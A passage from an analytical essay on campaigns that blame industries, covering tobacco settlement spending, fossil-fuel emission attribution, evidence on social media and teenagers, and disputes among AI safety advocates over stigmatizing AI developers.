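California, New York and several other states did not join the brief, according to California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris' Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision*, and the states that did told Philip Morris they would sue if it missed the payment. Matthew Myers, who led the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, called the company's warning a "blackmail threat", according to KFF Health News' *$12B Bond Could Affect Philip Morris Settlement Payments*. The judge reduced the bond, and the Illinois Supreme Court threw out the award in 2005. Florida's legislature had gone further in 2000, capping appeal bonds at $100 million shortly before a jury awarded sick smokers $145 billion. FindLaw's *Money for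 Nothing* describes this as coming to the industry's rescue.

The states have also had to worry about the companies' market share. In 2006 an arbiter agreed with the companies that they were losing customers to rivals outside the settlement, a ruling that threatened to reduce yearly payments of $6.5 billion (Pew Charitable Trusts' *State attorneys generals to guard tobacco funds* (2006)). Several companies then withheld about $800 million, and many states sued for the money.

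These conflicts of interest come from the way the states chose to be paid. Blaming the companies made the lawsuits possible, but the states could have punished them without depending on their future sales by taking a lump sum, if the companies could have afforded one.

### Where the money went

The agreement didn't require the states to spend the settlement on reducing smoking, though many people assumed they would. The table shows how 46 states allocated about $56 billion from 2000 to 2005, according to Shames. It leaves out three categories of less than 2% each and money the states had not yet allocated.

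| Use | Share of the money |
|---|---|
| Health care | 30.0% |
| Budget shortfalls | 22.9% |
| General purposes | 7.1% |
| Infrastructure | 6.0% |
| Education | 5.5% |
| Repaying bonds | 5.4% |
| Tobacco control | 3.5% |
| Economic development in tobacco regions | 2.7% |
| Payments to tobacco growers | 0.9% |

The last two rows add up to slightly more than the states spent on tobacco control. Fifteen states also sold bonds backed by their future payments, which raised about $16 billion at once but committed later payments to the bondholders. In 2004, the states used 44% of the year's money to fill budget gaps.

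*Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* (Jayawardhana, Bradford and colleagues, 2014) found that a state's tobacco control tended to be weaker when it received larger settlement payments. The study compared each state's scores in 1999, 2002, 2004 and 2006 on an index of anti-smoking staff, capacity and policies. An extra dollar per resident was associated with a drop of 0.316 on the index.

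That number can't be the actual effect of each extra dollar. The index runs from about −2 to +4 and the average payment was $24 per resident, so a $20 increase would move the best state below the worst. Because each state's percentage is fixed, its payments move mostly with national cigarette sales, which makes it hard to separate their effect from other changes in those years. The study is reasonable evidence that the money didn't automatically strengthen tobacco control, but not that it weakened it.

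The states still collect far more from tobacco than they spend on reducing smoking. In the 2026 fiscal year they expect about $7 billion from the settlement and $14.7 billion from tobacco taxes, and they will spend $728.6 million on preventing smoking and helping people quit. According to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Report* (2026), that is 22% of what the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends. The states spent $749.7 million in 2002, so after inflation they have cut spending on these programs by nearly half.

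The campaigners have published a report on the underspending every year, which counts against the claim that the campaign made people want to punish the companies but left them uninterested in how the fines were spent. Governors facing a deficit would probably have diverted unrestricted money from any source. The fairest criticism is that proving a company guilty persuades people it should pay but gives legislators no reason to spend the money on the harm.

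Washington State is an example of what the money could do. It raised spending on tobacco control from $0.19 per resident in 2000 to $4.81 in 2005. *Effective Tobacco Control in Washington State* reports that adult smoking fell from 22.5% in 2001 to 17.6% in 2005, while the national rate fell by less than two percentage points. Starting from 2001 makes the program look more effective, because the state's rate had been only 20.7% in 2000. From 2000 to 2005, the rate fell by 3.1 points in Washington and 2.3 points nationally, so the state still did better, but by a much smaller margin.

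### Taxes and smoke-free laws passed anyway

Tobacco taxes and smoking bans made strong progress during the years of the heaviest attacks on the industry, which suggests that blaming companies did not crowd out other remedies. In 2002, while the truth campaign was on national television, 21 states raised their tobacco taxes, according to Governing, a magazine about state government. In Minnesota, the price of a pack rose by $0.76 in the year after the state's settlement with the industry. *The 20-year impact of tobacco price and tobacco control expenditure increases* records that state taxes rose by $3.10 and federal taxes by $0.77 over the following years, together adding about five times as much to the price as the settlement had.

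The settlement worked partly like a tax, because the companies passed the cost on to smokers. Cigarette sales fell by about 6.5% in 1999, mostly because of the higher prices. That probably saved lives, but it was an odd way to punish the companies, since the people they had deceived paid much of the bill. The agreement also restricted branded merchandise, marketing to young people, and sponsorship of concerts and sports.

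Cities and states banned smoking in restaurants and bars in the same period, and in 2009 Congress gave the FDA power to regulate tobacco products. Adult smoking fell from 23.2% in 2000 to 11.5% in 2021 (*State and Sociodemographic Trends in US Cigarette Smoking With Future Projections*). The American Lung Association's *State of Tobacco Control Report 2026* still gives 35 states an F for their tobacco taxes.

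Some of the same groups worked on both kinds of remedy. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which blames the companies for American smoking deaths, is now asking every state to add $1.50 to the tax on a pack of cigarettes. It estimates that this would prevent 275,400 early deaths. Campaigners think their attacks on the industry made such laws easier to pass because legislators became ashamed to take its side. That is plausible, but taxes and bans also spread in countries where campaigners attacked the industry much less. Blaming the industry at least doesn't seem to have prevented such laws.

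### Vaping and beliefs about nicotine

Critics have a stronger case on products that deliver nicotine without smoke. Burning tobacco causes most of the disease, so a smoker who switches completely to e-cigarettes is very likely to be better off. E-cigarettes also seem to help people quit smoking. According to the Cochrane group, which pools medical trials, about 9 in 100 smokers who use them to quit succeed, compared with 6 in 100 who use patches or gum. Supporters of moving smokers to less harmful products, an approach known as *harm reduction*, say health campaigners oppose these products largely because cigarette companies sell them.

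Many people do have the risks wrong. In *Perception of the relative harm of electronic cigarettes compared to cigarettes*, Malt, Verron and colleagues (2020) found that the share of American adults who thought e-cigarettes were less harmful than cigarettes fell from 41.1% in 2013–14 to 25.3% in 2015–16. They work for Imperial Brands, which sells both products, but used a large national survey that other researchers can check. These mistaken beliefs may also affect policy. *Support for e-cigarette policies*, a survey of smokers and former smokers in Britain, found that those with less accurate beliefs about nicotine and vaping wanted stricter rules on vaping.

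None of this shows that distrust of the industry caused the mistake. *Harm perceptions of e‐cigarettes and other nicotine products in a UK sample* (Wilson, Partos and colleagues, 2019) found that British smokers and recent ex-smokers also often misjudge nicotine patches and gum. Drug companies sell most of those, so anger at Philip Morris is a poor explanation. A simpler one is that people think nicotine itself causes cancer, perhaps because decades of health warnings about cigarettes didn't explain which part of the cigarette does the damage.

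Frightening news is another likely cause. Tattan-Birch, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Association of the US Outbreak of Vaping-Associated Lung Injury With Perceived Harm*, point out that most of the lung injuries in the 2019 American outbreak were linked to an additive in some cannabis vapes, and that news reports often omitted this. The outbreak can't explain the fall in the American survey, which ended in 2016. In England, where health officials encourage smokers to switch to vaping, the share who thought it was less harmful than smoking still fell from about 44% in 2014 to 27% in 2023.

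San Francisco is the best example of blame affecting policy. In 2019 the city banned the sale of e-cigarettes that lacked federal approval. At the time, none had that approval. Juul paid for a ballot measure to overturn the ban. Opponents campaigned against Juul and against Big Tobacco, since the parent company of Philip Morris USA had bought 35% of Juul, and more than four in five voters rejected the measure. Shops in the city could therefore still sell cigarettes, including Philip Morris USA's Marlboros, but not the e-cigarettes that smokers might have switched to.

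Campaigners had good reason to demand independent evidence before believing cigarette companies again. The companies had already sold light cigarettes as a safer product, and a federal judge found that they had lied about them. Juul became popular with teenagers who had never smoked. But much of the independent evidence now exists, and the companies' record of lying is no reason to disbelieve trials they didn't run.

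### Smokers who feel ashamed

In a survey of New York smokers that Jennifer Stuber and Sandro Galea published in 2009, about 1 in 13 said they had hidden their smoking from a doctor or other health worker. A 2015 review by Rebecca Evans-Polce and colleagues found that smokers who feel stigmatized sometimes resolve to quit, but sometimes become defiant, withdraw from other people or relapse.

Blaming the industry probably doesn't shame smokers. The truth campaign told its writers never to condemn them, and Garfield Mahood wanted to denormalize the companies partly to take the blame off their customers. Smoke-free laws seem a likelier source of shame, because they send smokers outside. Hanley-Jones and colleagues approvingly list the "negative symbolism" of the alleyways and parking lots where Australian smokers now stand among the ways that smoking has stopped being normal.

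Blaming companies may even relieve the shame. In 2004 Alison Chapple and colleagues published interviews with 45 British people who had lung cancer. Many felt that others blamed them for the disease, including some who had never smoked. Those who resisted that blame said the tobacco companies were the real culprits. The interviews are too few to show how common this was, but they suggest the critics are objecting to the wrong campaign, since an advertisement about a smoker's dreadful death is more likely to hurt someone with lung cancer than one about a cigarette executive's house.

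### Who produces the carbon

The charge of distortion is more serious for climate change, because the companies in the story produce a small part of the fuel. The think tank InfluenceMap now runs Richard Heede's accounts, which he previewed at La Jolla, as a public database called Carbon Majors. The table uses InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* and gives each figure as a share of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement.

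| Producer | 2024 | All years since 1750 |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 53.4% | 31.0% |
| Governments producing directly | 2.6% | 14.8% |
| Investor-owned companies | 23.7% | 24.1% |
| ExxonMobil alone | 1.58% | 2.79% |

The rest comes from producers too small to be included in the database. The ten largest emitters in 2024 were all wholly or mostly state-owned, led by Saudi Aramco and Coal India. ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell, BP and ConocoPhillips together accounted for 5.5%.

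The state-owned share grew partly because the previous edition of Carbon Majors moved coal from China and five other countries out of the national totals and assigned it to particular companies, many of them state-owned. But state-owned companies and governments together have produced more than investor-owned companies since the 1950s.

Nearly 90% of the emissions in the database come from burning the products after customers buy them. If ExxonMobil is typical, about 9 of every 10 tonnes in its total come from customers' vehicles, boilers and power stations. It is equally correct to attribute those tonnes to ExxonMobil, which chose to sell the fuel, to the customer who burned it, or to the customer's country. Each method assigns the whole tonne to one party, so a company's share measures how much of the world's fuel it supplied but can't measure how much blame it deserves.

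Such a share can still be the basis for a modest claim. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German power company RWE because melting glaciers threatened to flood his town. He asked RWE to pay about half of one percent of the cost of flood defences, roughly its share of the world's emissions. In May 2025 a German court dismissed the case because it judged the danger to his house too small, but it accepted that a company could in principle be liable. His claim was an unusually careful way to hold one contributor responsible for a diffuse harm, because he asked the company to pay only for its own part.

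New York and Vermont have passed laws that charge large fossil fuel companies for climate damage, and New York is seeking $75 billion. These laws would pay for sea walls and drains. They do much less to reduce emissions, because a charge for past sales doesn't change the profit on future sales.

### What happens if one company stops

Suppose ExxonMobil stopped producing oil. Its customers would look for other sellers, and the price would rise until the gap closed, partly because people used less oil and partly because other companies pumped more. If a 1% price rise reduces use by *D* percent and increases other companies' output by *S* percent, the share of the cut that really lowers world consumption is

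*D* / (*D* + *S*).

If *D* and *S* are both 0.3, which are invented but reasonable values, rivals replace half the cut. If rivals respond twice as strongly, they replace two-thirds. Removing ExxonMobil's 1.58% of global emissions would therefore save about 0.8% in the first case and 0.5% in the second. If it sold its wells instead of closing them, the saving would be close to zero.

Sales and mergers often shift emissions from one company's count to another's. The emissions counted as ExxonMobil's rose by about a fifth in 2024, when it bought Pioneer, a large Texan oil producer whose wells would have kept pumping without the sale. This makes it hard to assess the claim in Eco-Business' *Asian state-owned companies dominate global carbon emissions* that falling emissions at most investor-owned companies are evidence that public pressure works. Some of those companies may have responded to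 pressure, but others may have sold a field or had one run dry.

In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its emissions, including those from its customers, by 45% by 2030. An appeals court overturned the order in November 2024, partly because it reasoned that Shell could comply by no longer reselling other companies' fuel, and other sellers would supply that fuel instead.

### The reply that companies blocked the cure

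Campaigners accept that demand matters, but argue that oil companies spent decades blocking the laws that would have reduced it. On this view, the important emissions are the ones a carbon tax would have prevented, and ExxonMobil's share of production is irrelevant. This is their best argument, and it is also a reply to Bergkamp, who says that an honest warning would have been useless because consumers would have kept buying fuel. He is probably right about consumers, since a driver who gives up his car does almost nothing for his own climate, whereas a smoker who heeds a warning protects her own lungs. But a warning might have changed how drivers voted.

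InfluenceMap grades companies on their climate lobbying from A+ to F. It gives Shell and BP a C−, ExxonMobil a D, Chevron a D− and ConocoPhillips an E+. These grades are partly opinion, since InfluenceMap wants stronger climate policy and chooses the criteria, but few people doubt that the industry lobbies against limits on its products.

It is less clear how much difference the lobbying makes. In 2018 voters in Washington State rejected a carbon fee, with 43% in favor, after oil companies spent about $30 million against it. But the state's voters had also rejected a carbon tax in 2016, by a slightly larger margin, when oil companies mostly stayed out of the campaign. Some environmental groups had opposed that tax because they disliked how it would use the money. The two measures differed in many ways, so the comparison proves little, but plenty of voters evidently dislike paying more for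 fuel even when oil companies don't campaign against it.

Governments also obstruct climate policy. At the UN climate talks in Brazil in November 2025, more than 80 countries backed a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, but Saudi Arabia, Russia, China, India and others blocked it. Governments that opposed the plan control 17 of the 20 companies with the highest emissions in 2024, according to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*. *'Wrong side of history'* (Gilliver, 2026) reports that the state-owned companies "went on to block" the plan, but the governments blocked it, and they hardly need lobbying from companies they own.

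So the story about Exxon leaves out most of the world's fuel and some of the most powerful opponents of climate policy. But blaming Exxon may not have caused the omission. American campaigners concentrate on ExxonMobil because American courts can reach it, its old memos are public, and they have some influence over American policy and none over Coal India's. Their campaign also didn't stop Congress from subsidizing clean energy in 2022, when dozens of lawsuits against oil companies were under way. The greater danger is that supporters will overestimate what a victory would achieve. If all those lawsuits succeeded, Saudi Aramco would still be the largest emitter in the Carbon Majors database.

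### How much social media harms teenagers

Serious observers agree that tobacco and oil do great harm, but researchers still disagree about whether social media does much harm to the average teenager.

Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski published the best-known skeptical result in 2019. They used surveys of more than 350,000 British and American adolescents and ran thousands of versions of the analysis, one for each reasonable way of measuring well-being and screen use. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06, and eating potatoes had nearly as strong a link to well-being.

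Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, two psychologists who think social media is a major cause of teenage depression, replied that this average hides the people most at risk because it combines boys with girls, and social media with television and games. When they and their colleagues looked only at girls and social media in the same kinds of data, they found correlations of up to about 0.2. A correlation of 0.2 explains about 4% of the differences, ten times the earlier figure. Both results can be correct because they measure different things. Neither shows whether social media use or unhappiness came first, since an unhappy girl may spend more time on her phone.

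Studies that can say something about cause mostly find small effects:

| Study | What it compared | Effect on mental health or well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues (2020) | American adults paid to leave Facebook for four weeks, and others who stayed | 0.09 standard deviations better |
| Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) | US colleges that got Facebook early, and those that got it later | 0.085 worse |
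| Ferguson (2024) | 27 experiments, pooled | 0.09, not clearly different from zero |
| Allcott and colleagues (2025) | Americans who left Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election, and others who left for one | 0.04 better |

An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is small for one person but can be large across a country. Suppose 15% of teenagers are depressed, and social media raises every teenager's symptoms by that amount. If symptoms follow a bell curve, the share who are depressed rises to about 17.5%, or one extra case for every 40 teenagers.

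But it is too small to explain the rise in depression among American girls. The share who had a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12% in 2010 to about 23% in 2019. By the same arithmetic, that rise would require a shift of more than 0.4 standard deviations, at least four times the effect in these studies.

Haidt reasonably objects that experiments on individuals could miss the benefit of everyone leaving together, since quitting Instagram for a month while all your friends stay on it may just make you lonely. The college study partly avoids this problem because Facebook reached whole campuses at once, and the study still found an effect of only 0.085. But its subjects were students using the much simpler Facebook of 2004 to 2006, before endless feeds and "like" buttons, and the effect on a 13-year-old today could easily be larger. In 2023 a committee of the National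 Academies concluded that the research didn't show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. That seems a fair reading, though it doesn't mean that the platforms are safe for every child.

The comparison with Big Tobacco hides this uncertainty. It encourages people to assume that the companies' internal research contains a finding as firm as the link between smoking and lung cancer, but no finding made public so far is close to that firm. It may also distract from other possible causes of distress, such as pressure at school, trouble at home and less time with friends in person. Haidt himself thinks the loss of unsupervised play is half the problem, but politicians give that part of his argument much less attention.

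### Australia's minimum age

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube and several other big platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Companies that don't comply can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. By mid-January the platforms had shut off about 4.7 million accounts.

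Australia's minimum age for social media accounts owes less to accusations of corporate wrongdoing than one might expect. The premier of South Australia, an early supporter, took up the idea after his wife read Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*. Haidt gives a structural explanation, arguing that each parent gives in because every other child already has an account, and that a common rule would let them all hold out. Anger at the platforms presumably helped the law pass so quickly, but a government could reasonably adopt it even if Meta had never hidden anything.

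The law deals only partly with the features that campaigners and plaintiffs blame. A child without an account gets no notifications, no follower count and no feed built from a personal history. But children can still watch videos on some platforms without logging in, and news reports from the first weeks described teenagers passing the age checks by using an older person's face. YouTube complained that parents would lose the controls attached to a child's account. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but those controls do stop working when the child is logged out.

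The age limit leaves endless scrolling, autoplay and beauty filters unchanged for everyone over 16. If these features are harmful because of how they work, it is hard to see why they should become acceptable when a user turns 16. Defenders of the limit reply that a regulator can check whether a child has an account much more easily than it can decide which designs are addictive, and that companies can redesign a feature faster than a legislature can ban it.

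Other governments have targeted the design directly. A 2024 New York law restricts algorithmic feeds and overnight notifications for users under 18 unless a parent agrees. The lawsuits that ended in the Los Angeles verdict and in Meta's settlement with the states were also about design, and the settlement requires Meta to change its products for children. In this case, the campaign that blamed the companies has addressed the suspected cause of the harm more directly than Australia's age limit does. The Australian law is less than a year old, so it is too soon to know whether it has made teenagers happier.

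## How AI safety advocates have targeted developers, and their dispute about it

AI safety advocates spent years working for the leading AI developers, investing in them and going to parties with their staff, whereas few anti-smoking campaigners had friends at Philip Morris. When some advocates began to accuse the developers of endangering everyone, they started a dispute with colleagues who thought they could do the most good by working inside the companies.

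### One big community

In AI research, "capabilities" work makes systems more powerful and "safety" work makes them less dangerous. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine an oil industry organized the same way. Exxon and Shell would do "fossil fuel capabilities", Greenpeace would do "fossil fuel safety", and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. Two of the biggest AI safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, which were also the two biggest capabilities companies.

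People worried about AI had helped start these companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote a doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. OpenAI's founders warned how much damage badly built AI could do. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to create a more safety-conscious rival. According to Alexander, most of the $580 million Anthropic raised in one round came from rationalists and effective altruists, members of two overlapping movements that took the danger of AI seriously early on.

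Alexander called the case for turning against the companies "pretty slim". He thought a climate-style shaming campaign would mainly hurt the companies that cared about the criticism. If OpenAI and DeepMind slowed down, companies like Facebook, whose chief executive had called warnings about extinction irresponsible, would take the lead. Advocates would also lose their access to the newest models, and AI researchers might come to see them the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

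This argument is strongest against shaming companies one at a time. A law that bound every developer wouldn't give the least careful one an advantage, at least within a single country. Alexander considered regulation but worried that American rules wouldn't bind China.

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, argued the opposite in early 2023 in an exchange with Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. Responding to Karnofsky's published advice for AI companies, Miller said the best thing they could do was stop their research, and that if they wouldn't, advocates should treat them as evil until they did. Karnofsky answered that he would consider a reliable, worldwide way of stopping AI, but that "partial progress toward that goal is worse than none" if it slowed only the cautious companies. Karnofsky is married to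 Anthropic's president and later joined the company. These ties don't make his argument wrong, but they show how close the two sides were.

### Protests outside the offices

Advocates who stayed on good terms with governments and companies had some success. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a late 2025 article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, credits them with helping to bring about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. Safety researchers inside the companies had also won computing power for their work. But President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law.

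Meanwhile, PauseAI, a group that wants to halt development of the most capable AI, had begun holding small demonstrations. Holly Elmore, who runs its American branch, said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting." In 2025 a few activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike. Michael Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought an earlier PauseAI protest had been too brief to put pressure on anyone. The hunger strikers addressed their demands to the developers, whereas climate hunger strikers usually address governments.

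Felix de Simone, an organizer at PauseAI US who started out in environmental policy, told Transformer that the climate movement had learned from Exxon's lies not to trust industry. He complained that some AI safety people still saw certain companies as "good guys", although all the leading developers were in "the same race to the bottom". De Simone was making two arguments, as Tristan Harris had about social media. The comparison with Exxon implies that companies lie, but a race to the bottom would endanger people even if every company were honest.

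Some advocates doubted that a mass movement would help. The researcher Anton Leicht expected simplistic slogans to dominate it and lead to misguided proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, feared allying with people who care passionately but misunderstand the problem, and cited as an example the dispute over how much water data centers use. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, thought experts underestimated the public. But she also thought the climate movement held together because its factions shared an overall goal. It is hard to name a goal shared by striking Hollywood writers, neighbors of a data center and researchers who fear extinction.

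### Blunt warnings and moral stigma

Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) accused many fellow advocates of cowardice for hiding their beliefs. He described a dinner with an elected official at which the other guests' boldest remark was that future AI might help Iranians with nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, and said this could start within three years.

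Soares thought timid warnings could even arouse suspicion. In 2024, the California legislature weakened a bill, SB 1047, until it required AI companies to do little more than file annual safety reports, and the governor vetoed it anyway. One of the bill's drafters concluded that a milder version might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians took the bill for an ordinary attempt to regulate a new industry, since people who expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports. He admitted that the veto fitted both explanations.

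His main evidence that bluntness works was the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his then-forthcoming book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise. But seven is a small sample, and most of the elected officials they asked declined to comment.

In a footnote, Soares defined courage as naming the real problem plainly. He wrote that it is "not about being impolite", and he did not ask people to blame individuals. His example showed how someone could speak plainly to a senator who disagreed while still offering to work with them. He even considered it courageous for a developer to say that nobody should be allowed to race toward superintelligence, but that they are building it because they expect to do it better than the next company.

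Commenting on Soares's essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, Miller agreed that advocates should be blunt but argued that they also had to stigmatize the people who lead, fund, work in and defend the industry. "We have to denounce them as the Bad Guys," he wrote.

His best argument was about credibility, that a parent who says a stranger is threatening the children but stays polite to the stranger gives everyone reason to think the threat isn't real. He also argued that laws depend on officials willing to enforce them, and that police won't use force against wealthy AI researchers unless officers already think the work is wrong. In 2023 he had thought regulation would probably fail, and had proposed stigma mainly as a substitute. By 2025 he was also arguing that stigma would make regulation possible.

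Miller added that advocates had tried friendly persuasion for a decade and the companies had only sped up. He wanted people who quit to have a way back into respectable society if they exposed what their employers were doing. He cited the movements against slavery, vivisection, landmines and chemical weapons as examples of stigma working. But he listed only successes, which is the weakness Benford found in his own field's research.

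Other participants objected that people can do terrible things without being evil. Several were willing to say AI company employees were probably taking part in an atrocity, but not that most had bad characters. One thought working at an AI company required less of a moral failing than working at a tobacco company, though the consequences could be much worse. An OpenAI safety researcher said the hostility, which by then included a comparison with Adolf Eichmann, only made him less willing to talk to such critics.

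Another participant argued that stigma works only once most people agree. Where nearly everyone eats meat, a vegan who calls meat-eaters murderers forces onlookers to decide who is the villain, and they usually pick the vegan. Miller replied that most people were already worried about AI but didn't know how many others were. Someone else pointed out that few people build superintelligence, so accusing those who do doesn't insult the audience. The truth campaign attacked cigarette companies and never condemned smokers for the same reason. This argument will be weaker if people come to feel that attacks on AI are attacks on their own jobs.

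The critic of stigma also argued that campaigns against tobacco, fossil fuels and nuclear weapons targeted companies and leaders and mostly left ordinary researchers alone. If so, the tobacco record supports stigmatizing an AI company but offers very little evidence about stigmatizing its ordinary researchers.

Soares thought it reasonable to ask whether avoiding the word "evil" was a failure of courage. But he asked people to avoid arguing about whether AI company employees are evil, because he thought the subject tended to attract controversy for its own sake. He has since supported a public accusation against a company, but that did not go as far as Miller's campaign against its staff.

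### The case against making enemies

In 2026 another LessWrong post argued against hostility more generally. Its author thought that activists were "promoting enmity" between the people with power over AI, often to attract attention. If two groups believe they can reach their goals only by destroying each other, they stop looking for deals that would suit both and become more likely to fight. With advanced AI on either side, the fight could be catastrophic.

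The post's main example was a message in which Yudkowsky warned Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that AI company leaders would discard him like used toilet paper. The author thought the prediction was wrong, but objected to the message even if Yudkowsky believed it. Someone who believes that two leaders hate each other can still choose how often, how forcefully and where to say so. Saying it to one colleague does little harm, but a post that millions read could help turn the leaders against each other.

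Some readers replied that enmity is often one-sided, and that if company leaders already treat the public or politicians as an obstacle, keeping quiet about it does not help the victims. One said that no compromise was possible with people building something likely to destroy humanity, and that they had to be stopped. Another worried that speakers who try not to create enemies will soften the truth.

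The post describes how hostility might lead to disaster but gives no example of this happening. Research on the devil shift gives the argument some support. But the danger comes mainly from people who control armies or powerful AI. An activist who insults a programmer is much less likely to start a war, but may well lose a source of information.

Those who favor working inside the companies also argue that somebody has to do the safety research, and that outsiders often can't get access to the models. One Anthropic employee, responding to a long attack on the company, said he had written down what it would have to do to make him quit. This is a serious attempt to avoid making excuses for an employer, but outsiders can't check whether he chose the right conditions.

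Insiders may also find it hard to speak. OpenAI and Anthropic both used severance agreements that restricted criticism by former staff, and Anthropic changed its practice only after OpenAI's had become a scandal. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, and that one of them believed it was because they had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. If that employee is right, safety staff have influence only until safety conflicts with those interests.

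The dispute has changed little since 2022. In the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (*AISN #85*), Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) described advocates as still divided between persuading developers to stop and keeping the most responsible developers in the lead.

### A threat at OpenAI

Late in 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an activist allegedly made a threat. According to Transformer, the activist was described as a senior member of Stop AI, a group opposed to superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI both issued statements condemning violence. Several groups, including PauseAI, already forbade members from doing anything illegal.

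Transformer reported this within days, while the facts were still emerging, and its account doesn't establish the activist's motive. So the lockdown is poor evidence that harsh language about AI companies leads to violence. A frightened person who believes the world is about to end may turn violent without being told whom to blame. Still, the truth campaign's website had already shown, with much lower stakes, that organizers can't control what people do with the anger they arouse.

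Rogers told Transformer that a movement's radical wing can help or hurt it. Social Change Lab credits Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads, with drawing attention to home insulation and helping more moderate groups make progress, even though the public disliked the roadblocks. But Rogers thought violence could discredit a whole movement. Leicht worried that mass protest would tie respectable AI safety organizations to people the public regards as cranks.

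### "Not a safe AI company"

Until 2026, most public criticism from researchers who quit AI companies was about OpenAI. That September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and criticized both. According to Fortune (2026), he thought OpenAI's staff hadn't fully grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected any rival to be less responsible.

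Coxon's post had 159 million views within days, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026), a column that discloses that Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic. Viewing a post is an even weaker sign of agreement than retweeting it, but the subject was now widely known.

By then the companies' own people were asking for some of what the protesters wanted. In July more than 1,100 AI company employees, nearly half of them from Anthropic, had signed a public statement about the pace of AI development. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covered an open letter that month calling for controls on that pace. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the heads of leading developers called for a slowdown after Coxon resigned. Campaigners would find it difficult to accuse these people of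 hiding a danger they keep announcing, but could still accuse them of hypocrisy.

That accusation came on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They object that the company warns about recursively self-improving AI, which builds better versions of itself, "yet races to build it first", and that it uses a reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* acknowledges in its introduction that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as the safe one.

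The record largely supports the charge that Anthropic is racing to build something it calls dangerous. The company's defenders dispute that this is wrong, because they think somebody will build such systems and would rather it were Anthropic.

The charge about broken promises is also mostly accurate. The center complained in its announcement that Anthropic had weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. But the statement's claim that Anthropic did this "quietly" is doubtful, because the change was in the news at the time. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute commented on it then, though her complaint, unlike the center's, was that Anthropic had always worried too much about distant catastrophes and too little about harm from present technology, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

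The statement accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", while the center's announcement accuses it of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Someone who thinks there is too much regulation can sign the first, but the second is a complaint that there is too little. There is some evidence for the second accusation. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) examined a leaked draft of Anthropic's federal bill and thought it was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

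The charge probably had to be vague to bring these signers together. Some, including Soares, Miller and the heads of PauseAI and ControlAI, want to stop or slow the race. Others include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which distributes AI models anyone can download. Tristan Harris and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben also signed. "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything," said Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, who has also advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.

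They could agree on a culprit. In their statement they propose no law and ask only that people "reject" the company's attempt to gain power. In Benford and Snow's terms, the statement offers a diagnosis without a remedy, and a remedy would have split the coalition. An advocate of downloadable models wants more companies to have powerful AI, while PauseAI wants nobody to build it. The French developer Mistral made the first kind of argument in July, when a report criticized AI companies' safety practices. Mistral told Axios that a few companies deciding in private what was safe for everyone was itself a risk (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

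Earlier in 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* had attributed the same broken promises to a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which gives developers more reason to loosen them further. This structural explanation and the later account can both be true, but only the later one gives readers someone to be angry at.

Anthropic had already defended itself against similar charges in September, after Coxon accused it of gambling with people's lives. A spokesperson told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). The company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities, which are a relevant answer, and to its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it had weakened that policy in February.

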